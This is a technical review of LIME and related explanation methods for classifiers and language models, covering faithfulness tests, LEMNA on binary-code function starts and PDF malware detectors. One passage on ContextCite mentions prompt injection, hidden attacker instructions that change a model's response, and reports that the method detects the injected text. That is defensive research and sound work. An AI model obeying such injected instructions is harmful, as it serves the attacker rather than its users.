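LIME came first in two of these six cases, and Atanasova and colleagues rank it as the best method that doesn't use gradients. Gradient methods did best overall and on faithfulness alone. On film reviews, LIME did not do much better than random scores. These reviews average 835 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 27 for the sentence pairs and 21 for the tweets, and LIME's estimates should get worse as inputs get longer. Length can't fully explain LIME's poor results, though, because it also did poorly on the CNN's sentence pairs, which are short.

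Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, reached a rather different ranking. They explained ordinary BERT classifiers with six methods and compared the methods on three measures of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the predicted class's probability, in percentage points, when the top-ranked tokens are masked, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the average drop when only those tokens remain, so lower is better. They averaged both over cut-offs from 10% to 90% of the tokens. The third measure uses texts spliced together from passages of different classes, and is the share of the positive credit for each class that falls on its own passage. On this measure, LIME scored below Shapley value sampling and DecompX on all three datasets. The table shows the other two measures, with comprehensiveness first.

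| | News topics | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 45.0 / 0.1 | 51.5 / 6.1 | 22.6 / 14.3 |
| Shapley value sampling (black-box) | 44.0 / 0.5 | 58.3 / 2.4 | 44.9 / 2.4 |
| DecompX (white-box) | 52.2 / 0.9 | 57.9 / 2.4 | 44.9 / 2.7 |
| Sequential Integrated Gradients (white-box) | 27.0 / 3.4 | 29.3 / 14.1 | 37.3 / 5.1 |
| Input × gradient (white-box) | 15.3 / 10.2 | 18.3 / 17.0 | 19.2 / 18.9 |

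Here LIME easily beats both gradient methods on news and film reviews. I'd be careful with that result because of how the gradient methods were set up.

A gradient method returns one value for each dimension of a word's embedding, and researchers have to combine these values into a single score for the word. When Atanasova and colleagues tested input × gradient with BERT on sentence pairs, it scored 0.80 when they combined the values by taking the vector's length and 0.36 when they took the average. Wang and colleagues sum the values, which ranks words in the same order as averaging. Their gradient methods may therefore have been at a disadvantage, just as LIME can be when it is the comparison method.

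The comparison with Shapley value sampling avoids this problem because that method also only removes words and measures the output. LIME matches it on news, does somewhat worse on film reviews, and has half its comprehensiveness on hate speech. The reason for the last result is unclear.

One possible cause is the broken text that LIME feeds to the classifier. *LIME-LLM* (2026) replaces word deletion with fluent rewrites from a language model and does significantly better than standard LIME on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) states more generally that an explanation based on masking is valid only if the model was trained on masked inputs. Otherwise the score for a sentence with a word removed may reflect the model's unfamiliarity with broken text as much as the missing word. The classifier may not be able to judge "I hate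 movie" correctly, even though a person easily can.

### Images and the choice of patches

For images, LIME's explanation depends heavily on how the software divides the picture into patches. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) points out that crude patches bring irrelevant pixels into the explanation. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* measured the effect of segmentation using a ResNet-50, a CNN, that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. It compared two standard superpixel algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, with boxes drawn around the text by character-recognition software.

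| Components | Consistency between runs | R² of the surrogate | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

The insertion score starts from a fully masked page and restores the components in order of importance. It is high if the classifier's confidence recovers quickly. Text boxes did best on all three measures, with the same classifier and method. They also gave LIME fewer components to estimate. This probably accounts for some of the gain, because adding finer and finer grid cells to the boxes made the explanations less consistent again.

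The study also tested whether LIME could reveal that classifiers rely on the identification codes that many documents in this collection carry, which differ by document type, instead of the rest of the page. LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC superpixels, the code reached the top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39, too low for an analyst to notice. The husky experiment worked because snow fills large patches, but SLIC merges a small code with the background around it. Anyone who applies LIME to security data must also choose components, usually without a standard segmentation to start from.

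### Linear surrogates for language models

Since 2024, researchers have applied LIME's idea to large language models, which generate text instead of choosing a class. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) try to identify which sentences in a supplied document led a model to write a particular statement. They remove random subsets of the sentences, record the probability that the model would still produce the same statement, and fit a sparse linear surrogate with Lasso.

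Unlike LIME, ContextCite samples uniformly from all subsets without proximity weights, and it predicts the logit of the probability, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of p itself. Some effects add up in the logit but not in the probability. Suppose the statement has probability 0.9, removing sentence A divides its odds by 10, removing B divides them by 100, and removing both divides them by 1,000. The probability drops by 0.43, 0.82 and 0.89, and the first two drops don't add up to the third. The logit drops by 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9, and the first two do add up to the third.

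Lasso can work with fewer samples than components when most of the true coefficients are close to zero. In one example, 32 samples were enough for a document of 98 sentences because only two sentences mattered much. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same procedure for single tokens and gives the same reason for its success.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three question-answering and summarisation datasets. With 32 samples, it matched or beat rankings based on attention, gradients, semantic similarity and the removal of one sentence at a time. They also tested it on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. When an attack changed the response, ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time. This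 is a favourable case for a linear surrogate because a single component causes the whole effect.

In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) measured how closely such surrogates fit. They ran LIME and calculated R² on 10,000 new random maskings of each input, which included heavily masked inputs as well as ones near the original. For DistilBERT, a small transformer that classified film reviews, LIME's average R² fell steadily from 0.83 on texts of 8 to 15 words to 0.59 on texts of more than 1,000 words. For Llama-3.2-3B answering questions, it was between 0.29 and 0.46 with words as the masked units and between 0.38 and 0.53 with sentences.

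Sampling noise explains little of this, because each method had at least 16,000 samples per input and a 15-word text has only 32,768 possible maskings. Most of what LIME missed was interaction between components. SPEX, which adds terms for combinations of components, reached an R² of 1.00 on the shortest reviews, 0.71 on the longest, and 0.48 to 0.87 on the question-answering tasks. In one example from the paper, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score each word separately give positive weight to both "never" and "fails" and miss the double negative. KernelSHAP did far worse than LIME. Its R² was negative on most of the longer inputs, which means its predictions were worse than always guessing the average. Kang and colleagues note that Shapley values are meant to add up to the model's full output, not to predict its output on masked inputs.

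Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who used one of the same datasets, call linear surrogates "often quite faithful", a more favorable view than these figures suggest. But they worked with different models and judged the surrogate mainly by its rankings. A surrogate with an R² of 0.53 on an input has a correlation of at least 0.73 with the model's actual scores, so it can rank maskings fairly well while getting the size of their scores wrong.

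In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) estimated how much ignoring interactions distorts the ranking of components. They removed the components that each method ranked as most influential and measured the change in the output. The components chosen with interactions in mind changed it over 20% more than those chosen by Lasso. Extra samples did not close the gap in fit, because Lasso's R² levelled off while that of the interaction model kept rising. They also found that when a combination of components was important, the smaller combinations within it were usually important too. This may explain why the loss was only moderate, since a linear surrogate would often pick up the parts even though it couldn't represent the whole combination.

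The richer surrogates are harder to interpret. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) finds that SPEX has better fidelity, but that researchers still have difficulty interpreting complex interactions between words. Simple linear fits therefore remain in use. For example, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a version of LIME with proximity weights and Lasso for prompts of 15 to 24 sentences.

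The number of queries is a further obstacle, since LIME must run the large model on every perturbed sample. To avoid querying a closed model repeatedly, *RoPE-LIME* (2026) takes text that the model generated and fits the surrogate to a smaller open model's probabilities for that text. This assumes that both models rely on the same parts of the prompt. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested that assumption by removing sentences from yes-or-no questions and their supporting passages, and found a median agreement between models of only 0.451. Even when two models gave similar predictions, their attributions agreed less. The best-matched pair, two versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters, reached 0.826. An explanation computed on a substitute model may therefore describe that model better than the one it replaces.

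## Finding function starts in binary code: LIME against LEMNA

Doubts about how well LIME explains recurrent networks come largely from tests on one network, which finds where functions begin in machine code. Guo and colleagues ran LIME and LEMNA on it, and LEMNA did far better on every measure they used. How much this counts against LIME depends on how LEMNA works and on what produces a high score on those measures.

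### The detector

Developers often strip compiled programs, which removes the table that records where each function is. *XDA* (2020) defines function boundary recovery as finding the address of each function's first byte and the address just after its last. Compiler optimization makes this harder because it can remove the prologue, the standard instructions at the start of a function. Guo and colleagues looked only for the first byte of each function.

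They followed the design of Shin and colleagues and trained a small bidirectional RNN with eight recurrent hidden units. A bidirectional RNN processes a sequence both forwards and backwards, so its output for one byte can depend on the bytes on either side. They compiled a standard collection of 2,200 binaries at gcc's four optimization levels, from O0 (none) to O3 (the most), cut the code into sequences of at most 200 bytes, and trained a separate network for each level.

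In the hexadecimal byte sequence 90 90 90 90 83 ec 4c, the four 90s are padding, and 83 ec 4c is a single instruction that reserves memory for a function's local variables. The network receives these bytes as decimal numbers (144, 144, 144, 144, 131, 236, 76) and returns the probability that a function starts at each one. It gives 0.99 for 83 and 0.01 for each of the others. An explanation ranks the bytes by how much they contributed to one of these outputs, here the 0.99. LEMNA ranked the padding before 83 highest, which makes sense because gcc often inserts padding to align the start of a function.

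All four networks were 99.99% accurate, but accuracy is a weak measure here. The reported errors imply that each test set had only about 9,000 to 10,000 function starts among its four to five million bytes, so a detector that never reported a start would be about 99.8% accurate. Precision and recall are better measures, and both were at least 98.5% at every level.

### How LEMNA works

LEMNA creates perturbed samples as LIME does, by nullifying random bytes, but it fits a different surrogate, which combines two ideas.

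The fused lasso limits how much the coefficients of neighbouring bytes may differ:

|β₂ − β₁| + |β₃ − β₂| + … + |β_M − β_(M−1)| ≤ S

βⱼ is the coefficient of byte j, M is the number of bytes, and S is a limit that the user sets. A small S makes the coefficients of neighbouring bytes nearly equal, so these bytes tend to enter the explanation together. Guo and colleagues expect the explanation of the review to include the whole phrase "not worth the price" instead of just "not". Grouping neighbouring bytes is also reasonable for code, because machine instructions usually span several adjacent bytes.

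The fused lasso changes which bytes appear together in the ranking, but it does not represent the dependence between bytes, since the surrogate still adds up one coefficient per byte.

The mixture regression model is meant to deal with curved decision boundaries. It uses K linear models instead of one:

y = Σ πₖ (βₖ · x + εₖ)

The weights πₖ add up to 1, each βₖ is a full list of coefficients, and εₖ is normally distributed noise with variance σₖ². If the network's output is nonlinear, different linear models can fit different groups of perturbed samples.

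Nobody knows in advance which sample belongs to which model, and the models can't be fitted without knowing that. LEMNA solves this with expectation maximization, which starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. The first step calculates how far each sample i belongs to each model k:

rᵢₖ = πₖ N(yᵢ; βₖ · xᵢ, σₖ²) / Σₗ πₗ N(yᵢ; βₗ · xᵢ, σₗ²)

where N is the normal density. Suppose there are two models with equal weights and a standard deviation of 0.1, and they predict 0.9 and 0.6 for a sample whose true output is 0.85. The first model's share of that sample is then about 95%. The second step updates the models. Each weight πₖ becomes the model's average share, each variance is recalculated from the model's errors, and the coefficients are refitted under the fused lasso to the samples assigned to that model. The two steps repeat until the results settle.

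Finally, LEMNA selects the linear model that best approximates the decision boundary near the input and ranks the bytes by that model's coefficients. For function starts, Guo and colleagues used 500 perturbed samples, K = 6 and S = 0.0001. Each explanation took about ten seconds.

### What the mixture changes in a small example

The detector described earlier outputs 1 only if bytes A and B are both present. With equal weights on the four combinations, LIME's surrogate predicted 0.75 for the full input. A mixture of two linear models can fit better. One model has coefficients of 0 and 0 and fits all three combinations where the detector outputs 0. The other has coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 and fits the full input exactly. LEMNA would use this second model to explain the input, with zero error there, but A and B would still be tied at the top of the ranking, as they were with LIME.

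The error is zero only because LEMNA selects the right model for this input, which it can do because it already has the network's output for that input. Averaging the models instead would give another linear model, because the weights πₖ don't depend on the input. If the empty input counts half towards each model, the weights are 0.625 and 0.375, and the averaged prediction for the full input is 0.375, which is worse than LIME's. Guo and colleagues don't say whether they scored the selected model or the average, but the very small errors they report are more consistent with scoring the selected model.

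The fused lasso also has a drawback. If we add a byte C that the detector ignores, the second model should have coefficients of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for A, B and C, but with S = 0.0001 all three must be within 0.0001 of each other. The best common value for the two samples that contain both A and B is about 0.385, so C's coefficient is almost as large as those of A and B. A and B still rank above C, but only by 0.0001.

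The gap between the largest and smallest coefficients in the whole sequence can never exceed S. Even if the surrogate works with raw byte values of up to 255, a gap of 0.0001 changes the prediction by less than 0.03. Taken literally, the published setting gives all 200 bytes nearly equal coefficients in each linear model, so the explanation depends on tiny differences between those coefficients.

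### The tests and the results

The first test compares the surrogate's prediction with the network's output and reports the root mean square error:

RMSE = √( Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)² / n )

Here pᵢ is the network's output for test input i, and p̂ᵢ is the prediction of the surrogate that explains that input. Each explanation is therefore scored only at the input itself, not on the perturbed samples around it.

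| Optimization level | LIME | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|
| O0 | 0.1784 | 0.0102 |
| O1 | 0.1532 | 0.0196 |
| O2 | 0.1527 | 0.0113 |
| O3 | 0.1750 | 0.0110 |

LIME's error was between 8 and 17 times as large as LEMNA's.

Three further tests check the selected bytes directly. The feature deduction test nullifies them, the feature augmentation test copies them into a random input of the opposite class, and the synthetic test keeps them and fills every other position with random values. In each test, Guo and colleagues measured the share of altered inputs to which the network gave the original label, in this case "function start". A good explanation gives a low share in the deduction test and a high share in the other two.

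In the deduction test, nullifying LEMNA's top five bytes left 25% or fewer of the inputs with their original label, and nullifying 35 left almost none. In the synthetic test, five bytes preserved the label in 85% to 90% of cases. With 25 bytes at optimization level O0, the shares were 5.8% for deduction, 93.9% for augmentation and 98.0% for the synthetic test. The paper plots LIME's results as curves without stating the numbers, and says LEMNA beat both LIME and random selection by a big margin.

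These are good results for LEMNA. The synthetic test is especially convincing for function starts, because they are so rare in ordinary code that random bytes alone should rarely produce one. The deduction test is easier to pass, since nearly every position is labeled "not a start" and damage close to a start may be enough to produce that label.

Random selection is a weak baseline for this task, however. In the fifteen cases that Guo and colleagues discuss, the highlighted bytes are close to the function start. Five bytes chosen at random from 200 will include none of the ten nearest to the start about 77% of the time. A better baseline would select the five bytes nearest the start without running any explanation method. If that did nearly as well as LEMNA, much of LEMNA's success could come from the fused lasso's preference for runs of adjacent bytes.

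### What a large error at the input means

LIME's high errors of 0.15 to 0.18 don't show that its rankings were wrong. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME's surrogate is generally wrong at the explained input even when the model is linear. A surrogate could also have an error of zero without explaining anything, if it ignored every byte and repeated the network's output.

The figures below are rough estimates of how LIME should behave on a detector that fires only when certain bytes are all present. They assume a sequence of 200 bytes, LIME's own sampling method, equal sample weights and ordinary least squares. The gap between the coefficients of a required byte and an irrelevant one comes from Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas, and the noise is the standard error of a coefficient.

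| Required bytes | Gap | Noise, 500 samples | Noise, 5,000 samples | Error at the input, unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.008 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.009 | 0.68 |

With unlimited samples, LIME ranks the required bytes correctly in every row, yet its error at the input ranges from 0.17 to 0.68. The errors that Guo and colleagues measured are about what a perfect ranking of two required bytes would produce, so they don't show that LIME ranked the bytes poorly. The real evidence against LIME on this task is their feature tests, which suggest that its rankings were not good.

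Guo and colleagues note in a footnote that they also tried SHAP and found it slow and less effective than LIME. KernelSHAP's surrogate matches the model exactly at the full input, so if they used a version that enforces this condition, its error on their first measure would have been zero. In that case, SHAP must have done worse than LIME on the feature tests, which would mean that a low error at the input does not guarantee a good feature ranking.

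### How LIME was set up

Guo and colleagues gave LIME 500 perturbed samples, the same number as LEMNA, to make the comparison fair. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 in their timing example and 15,000 in their text experiments. With up to 200 coefficients to estimate, 500 samples can do little to average out noise. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) gives an explicit formula for the values that the coefficients of LIME's image version approach as the number of samples grows, and finds these values meaningful for simple shape detectors. With few samples, the coefficients from a single run can be far from these values.

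With 500 samples, the largest of 200 coefficients produced by chance alone is typically about 0.11, almost three times the noise. The table above suggests that two or three required bytes would still stand out clearly, some of five would sometimes rank below irrelevant bytes, and ten would mostly be hidden by the noise. At O0, 95% of functions begin with the same three bytes, 55 89 e5, so 500 samples might well have been enough. But one common padding instruction at O2 and O3 is seven bytes long, and LIME could easily miss parts of it if the network needs all seven.

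The small sample handicaps LIME, but it probably doesn't explain all of the error. LIME's error was highest at O0, where the code is most regular. If the network there depended mainly on those three bytes, LIME should have found them, unless something else in the setup interfered. The nullified bytes may have done so. If nullifying means setting a byte to zero, the network receives 00, which is an ordinary value in machine code and occurs in padding instructions, so switching a byte off would replace one piece of evidence with another.

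Giving both methods the same number of samples is fair if querying the network is slow. Here the network was tiny, and the slow part was fitting LEMNA's surrogate. Warnecke and colleagues timed both methods with 500 samples on other security systems. LIME's regression took between 0.03 and 0.74 seconds per input, while LEMNA's took between 2.6 seconds and more than 11 minutes. LIME could have used many more samples in the same time. Guo and colleagues found that reducing LEMNA's samples to 300 barely changed its results, but they report no run of LIME with more than 500.

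LEMNA's surrogate also has more parameters. The LEMNA paper gives the count for a mixture as K × (2 + M), or 1,212 for six models (K) and 200 bytes (M), while a single linear model with an intercept has 201. The fused lasso removes most of this extra flexibility, but LEMNA can still choose among six models to match one known output. One would therefore expect a lower error at that output even if the extra models revealed nothing about the network.

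### Recurrence or curvature

LEMNA uses the fused lasso to handle dependent features and the mixture to handle curved boundaries. Since the experiment introduces both at once, it can't show which one helped.

Two more runs would have separated the effects of the mixture and the fused lasso, one with a single linear model under the fused lasso and one with a mixture but no fused lasso. The sensitivity tests include neither. Reducing K from 6 to 4 changes the error from 0.0102 to 0.0105, and raising S from 0.0001 to 0.001 changes it to 0.0114. Both values of S are small enough to force the coefficients close together, so no run removes the fused lasso, and no run uses a single linear model (K = 1).

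The PDF experiment in the same paper used a non-recurrent network and a setting for S that effectively switches off the fused lasso, yet LEMNA's error was still less than a quarter of LIME's. This suggests that the mixture, or the freedom to choose among its models, is enough to reduce the error at the input. If so, LIME's large error would be a general feature of fitting one linear model, not a problem specific to RNNs.

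To test whether recurrence causes LIME's poor explanations, one would need to train a CNN or an MLP on the same bytes and compare LIME's explanations of the different networks. If LIME did equally badly on all of them, the cause would be the data or the setup. Guo and colleagues did not make this comparison, so their result doesn't show whether LIME did badly because of the RNN or because of the machine code.

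### Using the explanations to repair the network

Guo and colleagues also give practical evidence that LEMNA finds the right bytes. In one case, the network missed a function that begins with 31 ed 5e, the usual opening of a program's start routine. LEMNA attributed the error to the preceding bytes 50 fd, which belong to a jump instruction that normally appears in the middle of functions. The researchers copied such misclassified inputs, replaced the five most misleading bytes in each copy with random values, and retrained the network with the copies added to its training data.

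| Level | Missed starts, before → after | False starts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| O0 | 3 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| O1 | 48 → 23 | 33 → 29 |
| O2 | 107 → 59 | 129 → 62 |
| O3 | 83 → 15 | 41 → 39 |

The improvement is consistent, but it is hard to tell how much of it comes from the explanations. The description of the released code, *Black-box explanation of deep learning models using mixture regression models*, calls this step patching the testing errors. The network therefore seems to have trained on altered copies of the same inputs later used to measure its improvement. The researchers also ran no control in which they randomized bytes chosen by LIME, or chosen at random, before retraining. The result therefore shows that the procedure can repair errors, but not that LEMNA is necessary.

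### Attempts to repeat the result

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison on function starts. The released code includes an example for optimization level O1 only. The code's description defines LEMNA as a mixture regression model with a fused lasso, but lists "Fused LASSO regression" as the contents of this example's folder. If the code fits only a single fused lasso regression, it leaves out the part of LEMNA that handles curvature and would not reproduce the paper's method.

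The closest thing to an independent check is a study by Warnecke and colleagues, who wrote their own version of LEMNA and compared it with LIME on four other security systems, including an RNN that reads source code. Both methods used 500 samples. The study measured descriptive accuracy, which is the model's score for its original class after the top-ranked features are removed, and summarized it as the area under the curve, where lower is better. LIME beat LEMNA on all four systems, averaging 0.582 against 0.702. It was also slightly more stable between runs.

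This reverses the earlier ranking, though on a different task. Warnecke and colleagues also used different settings, mixing three linear models instead of six and setting S to 0.001 for sequences, but the sensitivity tests suggest that neither change should matter much. Their test is similar to feature deduction, so the choice of measure doesn't obviously explain the reversal either. Each team wrote or configured at least one of the methods itself, and differences in the code may matter as much as differences between the methods.

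Warnecke and colleagues also found that LEMNA gave high relevance to a large share of the tokens on the source-code network. They attribute this to the fused lasso, which spreads credit as the example with byte C would predict. Such an explanation may contain the right tokens, but an analyst would still have to find them among the others.

Nadeem and colleagues later reused this version of LEMNA on tabular data. Because their features had no order, they set S to 10, which effectively switched off the fused lasso. They expected LEMNA to do better if they first sorted the feature values into bins, but they did not try to optimize it, so their results provide little evidence of how well LEMNA can perform.

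### Later non-linear surrogates

Other researchers have continued to replace LIME's linear surrogate. Knab and colleagues' survey includes variants that use random forests for signals and others that use regression trees to explain several classes together. For two recent methods, researchers report how closely the surrogate fits over a neighbourhood instead of at a single point.

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, introduce HF-LIME, whose surrogate uses multivariate adaptive regression splines. These are built from pieces such as max(0, x − t), which is zero up to t and then rises in a straight line, so a sum of them can bend. HF-LIME also replaces LIME's proximity weights by drawing its samples directly from a ball around the input. The researchers compared it with LIME and with LEMON, which samples from the same kind of ball but keeps a linear surrogate. They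 used five tabular datasets, three kinds of classifier and 50,000 fresh samples around each input.

LEMON, which improves the sampling but keeps the linear surrogate, had an average error 47.0% lower than LIME's. HF-LIME, which also replaces the surrogate, had an average error 64.8% lower. Most of the improvement therefore came from better sampling, and replacing the surrogate reduced the remaining error by 32%. The LEMNA experiment does not separate these two effects. The results suggest that curvature is only part of LIME's problem, at least on tables.

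The LIME figures in this study also need some caution. For an MLP on breast-cancer data, at LIME's default kernel width, LIME's error was 0.985, compared with 0.228 for LEMON and 0.287 for HF-LIME. Always predicting a probability of 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5. LIME's linear surrogate did much worse than that, probably because it was fitted on samples unlike those used for the test. LEMON's result shows that linearity did not cause the high error.

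NDT-LIME, from *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, first fits an ordinary decision tree to the perturbed samples. It then converts the tree into a small neural network with gradual splits instead of yes-or-no ones, and adjusts the splits to fit the samples better. The model to be explained was an MLP with four hidden layers, trained on eight tabular datasets, four of which are shown in the table. Stability here is the average cosine similarity between explanations from repeated runs.

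| Dataset | R², linear | R², plain tree | R², NDT-LIME | Stability, linear | Stability, NDT-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

NDT-LIME fitted better than the linear surrogate on seven of the eight datasets, sometimes by a wide margin. The linear surrogate fitted better on Ames Housing, so a more flexible surrogate doesn't always help. NDT-LIME also gave less consistent explanations, most clearly on Digits, a set of handwritten numeral images.

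Neither study used security data or a recurrent network. Shrestha and colleagues leave time series to future work, and the NDT-LIME paper does the same with text. Both studies measured how well the surrogate predicts the model's output, but neither removed the top-ranked features to check that the model depends on them. Their results support the claim that a linear surrogate often fits poorly, but they don't show whether LIME would rank the bytes around a function start correctly with 5,000 samples.

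## Malicious PDF files: two studies that disagree about LIME

The other detector in the LEMNA experiments classifies PDF files. Two teams have explained versions of this classifier with both LIME and LEMNA, so their results can be compared. Guo and colleagues found in 2018 that the features LIME chose were no better than randomly selected ones. Warnecke and colleagues later found that LIME clearly beat LEMNA and came close to the best white-box methods.

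### The classifier and the 2018 result

The dataset contains 5,000 harmless and 4,999 malicious files, each described by 135 features of its structure and metadata. Guo and colleagues changed every non-zero value to 1 to keep features with large values from dominating the training. The network therefore receives the same font value for a file with one font as for a file with forty. Warnecke (2024), in *Security Viewpoints on Explainable Machine Learning*, objects that this encoding destroys the numerical meaning of the features.

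The network was an MLP with hidden layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons that classified 98.64% of the test files correctly. LEMNA used 500 perturbed samples, six linear models and a fused-lasso limit of 10,000, which effectively disables the fused lasso.

LIME's error at the explained input was 0.1178, and LEMNA's was 0.0264. As with the function starts, this error is a poor measure of how well a method ranks features, so the feature tests matter more. Copying LEMNA's top five features into a file of the opposite class changed that file's label in 75% of cases, while LIME did as badly as random selection. Guo and colleagues attribute LIME's poor results to sparse feature vectors, which make the decision boundary uneven and hard to approximate with a linear model.

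They also used LEMNA to examine the network's mistakes. One malicious file had extra characters inserted into its JavaScript, so the features that count JavaScript markers were zero and the network classified the file as harmless. A harmless file that contained JavaScript set off a false alarm. After retraining on altered copies of such files, the network missed 10 malicious files instead of 28 and raised 5 false alarms instead of 13. This repair had the same weaknesses as the one for function starts.

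### Six methods, four systems and six criteria

Warnecke and colleagues, who had no explanation method of their own to promote, compared three black-box methods (LIME, LEMNA and KernelSHAP) with three white-box ones on four systems: the PDF classifier, two Android malware detectors, and an RNN that detects vulnerable source code.

One of the white-box methods ranks features by their gradients, but a gradient can be close to zero for an important feature if the network is already certain of its answer. Integrated Gradients (IG) instead adds up gradients along a straight path from a reference input x* to the actual input x:

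rᵢ = (xᵢ − x*ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x* + α(x − x*))/∂xᵢ dα

The reference is often a vector of zeros. In that case, a feature absent from the file gets a score of zero, because xᵢ and x*ᵢ are equal. The third method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts with the network's output and distributes it backwards through the layers. The scores in every layer add up to the same total, and the scores at the input layer are the explanation.

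The six criteria are descriptive accuracy, sparsity, stability, completeness, efficiency and robustness.

Descriptive accuracy, the score that remains after the removal of the top-ranked features, has this formula:

DAₖ(x) = f(x with its k top-ranked features set to 0)_c

Here c is the class the network originally predicted. Warnecke and colleagues average the resulting curve over many files, then compute the area under it.

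Sparsity measures whether a few features stand out. After scaling the relevance scores to lie between −1 and 1, the researchers compute the share of scores within a distance t of zero, called the mass around zero:

MAZ(t) = ∫₋ₜᵗ h(s) ds

The function h is the normalized histogram of the scores. The area under this curve from t = 0 to t = 1 equals one minus the average absolute score. An area of 0.9 therefore means that the average absolute score is 0.1.

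For stability, they run a method several times on the same file and compare the sets of top features, Tᵢ and Tⱼ, from each pair of runs:

IS(i, j) = |Tᵢ ∩ Tⱼ| / k

For PDF files k is 10, so a value of 0.4 means that two runs share four of their top ten features on average.

A method is complete if it gives a usable explanation for every possible input. Warnecke calls an explanation degenerate if it comes from an ill-posed fitting problem and consists, for example, only of zeros or of one repeated value. Black-box methods risk this when nearly all the perturbed samples stay in the original class. The check is the share p of the N perturbed samples that the network puts in a different class:

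p = (number of samples zⱼ with class(zⱼ) ≠ class(x)) / N

Warnecke and colleagues count an explanation as incomplete if p is below 5%. By this rule, 14.2% of the PDF explanations were incomplete. The rate was 26.5% for harmless files but only 1.1% for malicious ones, since removing features from a harmless file seldom makes it look malicious. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and a surrogate fitted to probabilities can still learn something from samples that never change class.

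Efficiency is the time it takes to produce an explanation. On robustness, Warnecke and colleagues conclude from earlier research that attackers can manipulate both black-box and white-box explanations.

The PDF results were as follows:

| Method | Descriptive accuracy (area, lower is better) | Sparsity (area, higher is sparser) | Stability | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.257 | 0.752 | 0.446 | 0.028 |
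| LEMNA | 0.405 | 0.727 | 0.304 | 2.6 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 0.716 | 0.411 | 0.43 |
| Gradients | 0.213 | 0.856 | 1.0 | 0.000008 |
| IG | 0.206 | 0.858 | 1.0 | 0.00005 |
| LRP | 0.213 | 0.856 | 1.0 | 0.000002 |

LIME's descriptive accuracy is much closer to IG's than to LEMNA's. Its explanations are less sparse than IG's, with an average absolute score of 0.25 compared with 0.14.

LIME's biggest weakness here is stability. When an analyst repeats an explanation, only four or five of the top ten features stay the same. This is still far from random, since two random choices of ten features out of 135 would have an average overlap of about 0.07. The white-box methods have an overlap of exactly 1.0 because they involve no random sampling.

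### What could explain the disagreement

Sparse features probably do not explain LIME's failure in 2018. Warnecke and colleagues used the same collection of files and the same conversion to zeros and ones, so their feature vectors were just as sparse. They did not compare LIME with random selection, but if LIME's area of 0.257 were no better than chance, LEMNA and KernelSHAP would have to be much worse than chance.

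The choice of test might matter more. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that explanation methods can rank differently depending on whether a test removes the most or least relevant features first. Descriptive accuracy removes the most relevant features, while Guo and colleagues' synthetic test keeps them and randomizes the rest, so the two tests could favour different methods. But Guo and colleagues' deduction test also removes the top features, and LIME apparently did badly on it too.

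A related difference concerns features that are absent from a file. Setting a feature to zero changes nothing if it is already zero, so the perturbed samples contain no information about that feature and a regression cannot estimate its coefficient. Yet when Guo and colleagues use LEMNA to explain why the network classified one file as harmless, the top five features include two JavaScript markers that are absent from the file. The paper leaves the reason unclear. Perhaps "nullifying" a feature meant something other than setting it to zero in this experiment, or perhaps the fitting procedure gave these features coefficients that the samples did not support.

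The absence of JavaScript is an excellent reason to consider a PDF harmless, but a version of LIME that only sets features to zero can never identify it, and neither can IG with a reference of zeros. Identifying it would not improve their descriptive accuracy, since removing an absent feature has no effect. It could help in the augmentation test, because copying the absence of JavaScript into a malicious file switches off that file's JavaScript features. If LEMNA could rank absent features and LIME could not, LEMNA had an advantage in that test, though this would not explain why LIME did no better than random in the deduction test.

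The second team's version of LEMNA also mixed three linear models instead of six. Warnecke later said three was the number suggested in the LEMNA paper, but that paper reports no results for three. The paper's sensitivity tests cover only binary code, so they don't show how much this choice matters for PDF files.

With either number, LEMNA had few samples per model. If 500 samples divide evenly among six models, each has about 83 samples to estimate up to 135 coefficients. With three models, each has about 167. Absent features may reduce the number of coefficients to estimate, but the fused lasso no longer constrains the rest. Such a model can fit its samples closely even when its coefficients are poorly determined. This may be why LEMNA had a low error in the first study but low stability in the second, although it makes the good results in the 2018 feature tests harder to explain.

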